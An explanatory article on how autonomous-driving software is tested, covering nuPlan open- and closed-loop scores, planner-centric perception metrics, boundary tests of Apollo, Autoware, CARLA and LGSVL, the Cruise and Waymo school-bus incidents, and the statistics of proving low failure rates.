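PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested. Most human drivers in the recordings stayed near the centre of their route, so a network can predict their paths well without using information about the traffic. In the simulator, PDM-Open's small errors accumulated, and in one published example it drove off the road.

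The last two rows compare PDM-Closed with PDM-Hybrid, which takes PDM-Closed's trajectory and lets a network adjust only the part more than 2 s ahead. The simulator's steering control uses only the first 2 s, so the adjustment doesn't change how the car drives, yet it doubles the open-loop score.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's results for several baseline planners, points out that the simulated traffic in the closed-loop tests follows almost the same rules as the Intelligent Driver Model, and that this may give that planner an unfair advantage. That doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because the model still scores 76 and PDM-Open 50 when the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. A more important limit is that nuPlan gives every planner the exact positions of all objects, so even its closed-loop tests don't test the link to sensor data.

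### Weighing perception errors by their effect

Standard detection scores give most errors of the same size the same penalty. A detector that misses a van in the car's lane can score the same as one that misses a van parked across the street, although only the first error causes a crash.

Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a different measure in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). It runs the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far apart the resulting probabilities for the car's future path are. If the detector misses the van in the lane, the planned offset changes from 0.70 m to zero and the measured difference is large, whereas missing the van across the street doesn't change the plan. A small error can also have a large effect. If the detector places the van's edge 0.2 m too far left,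 the planner needs an offset of 0.90 m, but the lane allows only 0.80 m, so it stops the car.

The test result depends on the planner. A detector that misses parked vehicles would look perfect if it were tested with a planner that ignores them, but a better planner might need the information that the first one didn't use.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested such measures in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) by connecting 16 detectors to a complete driving system in CARLA. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that also counts errors in position, size and speed, predicted driving better than average precision, which mainly counts correct detections. They advised against relying on planner-based measures alone. It seems sensible to use these measures to find the errors that deserve attention, and to judge the whole system with closed-loop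 tests.

### Four autopilots in critical situations

Closed-loop tests need situations that are difficult but possible to handle safely. If a simulator puts a wall 5 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car will crash however good its software is, so the test can't be used to judge the software. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) computed the limit of what is possible and tested four open-source autopilots around it: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL.

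Each test involves the car, a vehicle approaching on a conflicting route, and a vehicle further ahead on the car's own route. The car approaches cautiously, then has to decide whether to go. It faces this decision in four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road at a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights.

To find the critical distances, Li and colleagues first determined how far each autopilot needs to brake from a given speed, and how quickly it can accelerate. For crossing at a yield sign, three conditions follow:

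- The car can stop before the junction if it decides to wait.
- If it goes, it leaves the junction before the approaching vehicle arrives.
- After crossing, it can stop behind the vehicle ahead.

At 5 m/s, Apollo needs 6.1 m to stop, so the test starts 6.1 m before the junction, which is 24 m long. At full acceleration, Apollo covers these 30 m in about 3.8 s and leaves the junction at 11.1 m/s, a speed from which it needs about 20 m to stop. In those 3.8 s, a vehicle approaching at the speed limit of 80 km/h travels about 85 m. The critical case therefore has the approaching vehicle 85 m away and the other vehicle 20 m beyond the junction. With at least this much room, Apollo can safely cross or wait, so any crash is due to a fault in the autopilot.

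The researchers varied both distances from 0 to 320 m, at first in steps of 40 m and then more finely where the autopilot switched from waiting to going. They counted collisions, software failures and cars that got stuck across another vehicle's path. At junctions they also counted four violations: two vehicles being inside at once, stopping inside, entering on red, and still being inside when a side road got a green light.

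Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 revealed a defect, or 27%. The table gives the share for each autopilot, calculated from the published counts.

| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| Changing lanes | 33% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55% | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 28% | 17% | 0% | 100% |

Autoware's record of zero lane-change defects is less impressive than it looks, because the system never changed lanes in any of its 381 tests. The study counts this as safe caution, but a car that waited indefinitely behind the parked van would get the same score. Most of Apollo's lane-change defects were software failures rather than collisions. LGSVL stopped inside the junction in every traffic-light test.

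The most troubling result is that a longer distance to the approaching vehicle did not always make Apollo safer or more willing to merge. In one series, Apollo was waiting to merge from a standstill with plenty of free road ahead. It waited when the approaching vehicle was 85 m away and merged safely when it was 95 m away. At 90 m, Apollo started just as the other vehicle reached the merging point, and hit its side. In another series, at 15 m/s, Apollo merged when the other vehicle was 65 to 80 m away but waited when it was 90 to 150 m away.

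Testers often assume that a system that handles a hard case can also handle easier versions of it. This assumption justifies running a limited number of tests, but it does not hold for these autopilots. Driving examiners rely on it too. Sifakis argues that passing a human driving test would not qualify a machine to drive, because the examiner assumes a general understanding that the machine may lack.

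The researchers chose situations near the limit, so the 27% does not estimate how often the autopilots would fail on the road. They also gave the autopilots the simulator's exact object positions, and changed settings in Autoware and Apollo so that repeated tests would give the same result. The study therefore leaves out perception errors and some timing faults. Commercial systems may do much better.

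The decision software in these four autopilots consists largely of hand-written rules and optimisation, so the study by Li and colleagues mainly shows that traditional designs can fail badly too. It doesn't give much support to their conclusion that designers should limit AI to perception and use traditional methods for decisions.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and came to a stop. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph).

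Cruise and General Motors commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024. The engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical analysis and found that the software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling the car over to clear the road, but after a frontal collision the car should have stayed where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software did not classify or track them as a person.

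The planner and the steering worked correctly, but the state estimate contained the wrong type of collision and no pedestrian, so the system issued a directive to pull over. The pull-over manoeuvre would have passed a separate test, because that test would have started with a clear road. Testing collision detection separately might also have counted the event as a success, since the software did detect a collision.

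A closed-loop test with a person on the ground after an impact would have exposed the fault, if someone had thought to run it. A more general method is to insert errors deliberately. For each type of collision, engineers could give the rest of the system the wrong label and check whether the car does anything dangerous. Nobody would need to imagine the exact crash. This method would also have led engineers to ask why the car was allowed to move before it had located the pedestrian.

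In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so few test programmes would encounter one by chance.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a sign on its side, is out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around its front while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway its car was leaving, so the lights and stop arm were out of view.

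In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The company had finished installing the corrected software by 17 November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had by then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo said it had changed its software. NHTSA asked the company for an explanation, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

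The car in Atlanta stopped for the bus, so it had at least recognised something to stop for. The likely failure came afterwards, when the software dropped the goal of waiting before the bus had signalled that the stop was over. Waiting is an invariant goal for as long as the bus's stop arm is out, but the car treated it more like a transient one. If the arm was hidden, the software also needed to keep track of the bus and its probable state, as it must for a van beside the car.

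A useful test would place a simulated bus at many angles, including some that hide the arm, and check that the car obeys the rule for the whole stop. Checking only whether the car initially stops would have missed the Atlanta failure. The repair also needs its own test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of encounters end in an illegal pass, the cars must get through about 300 encounters without one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

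### How many hours without a failure

The same reasoning applies to driving as a whole. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of driving for a time T without any is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

T ≥ 3.0 / λ

For the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour that Sifakis asks for, this means 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one vehicle. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night would need more than 11 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 54,000 vehicle-years.

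The calculation also assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. Strictly speaking, every software update restarts the count unless the developer can show that the change does not affect safety. No company will leave its software unchanged for 11 years, so nobody will demonstrate 10⁻⁸ this way.

A less demanding target is to match human drivers, who in the US have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At an average of 30 mph, the human rate is one death in about 3 million hours, so Sifakis's target is about 30 times stricter.

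### What simulation and a safety case can add

Simulation helps most with situations that are rare on the road. Suppose a car encounters a parked van in fog once in every 1,000 hours. To keep failures in this situation below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car may fail in at most one of every 100,000 encounters. Showing this takes 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure. At 10 s each, they take about 830 hours of simulated driving, while the same number of encounters on the road would take 300 million hours.

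The calculation covers only this situation, and all the others have to share the same target. It also depends on how often the situation occurs in reality and how closely simulated fog resembles real fog, neither of which can be measured in the simulator. If the real detector misses vans in wet, patchy fog that nobody modelled, 300,000 clean passes prove very little.

Manufacturers often report simulated miles instead. Sifakis thinks this figure has no technical value unless the manufacturer explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones and which combinations of roads, traffic and weather they cover. For example, a billion miles on an empty motorway would provide no evidence about the van.

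Different simulators can also rank the same software differently. The NAVSIM benchmark runs short simulations from real recordings, but its other road users don't react to the car. Aich and colleagues found that its scores predicted driving performance less well in CARLA than they had on nuPlan. They suspect the cause is its assumptions about other road users.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence and assumptions for each. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires one. For the van, the smaller claims might be that the detector finds parked vans early enough, that the planner keeps the required gap, and that a separate emergency system brakes if either fails.

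Testing a main system and an emergency system separately can support a claim of a much lower failure rate than road tests alone. If the main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the emergency system fails to respond in one emergency out of 10,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing the main system's rate takes about 30,000 hours of testing, and showing the emergency system's rate takes about 30,000 emergencies, which engineers can stage or simulate. This works only if the two systems fail independently. If they share a camera and 1% of the main system's dangerous failures also disable the emergency system, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times higher.

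The difficulty therefore lies in the case's assumptions. Writing them down doesn't make them true, but it lets engineers and reviewers examine and challenge them. In the Cruise crash, the assumption was that the software would classify a collision correctly before choosing a response.

### Waymo's crash record

Road data cover every part of the link and every condition the cars met. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The peer-reviewed paper, written mostly by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with no one behind the wheel.

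The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

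Only a large error in the benchmark could explain differences this large. The benchmark relies partly on estimates, because police never hear of many minor human crashes, while Waymo must report its own. This underreporting matters less for serious crashes. The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths, since human drivers at the US average rate would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

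The comparison covers surface streets in areas that Waymo selected and mapped, not freeways. Waymo can also suspend service in bad weather, when some people still drive. The cars rely on remote staff, who Waymo says don't steer them. The result therefore reflects the software, maps, restrictions and remote staff together. It also averages over many software versions, some no longer in use when the study appeared.

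Within that domain, the record is good evidence that the link from sensor data to steering and braking works well enough to prevent most of the injury crashes human drivers have. It is weaker evidence about goals whose violation rarely causes a crash. The illegal passes in Austin injured nobody, so they would not have appeared in the injury statistics however many miles the cars had driven. At an average of 10 m/s, 56.7 million miles take about 2.5 million hours. Even if the cars had driven all those hours without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a bound more than a hundred times the rate Sifakis asks for.
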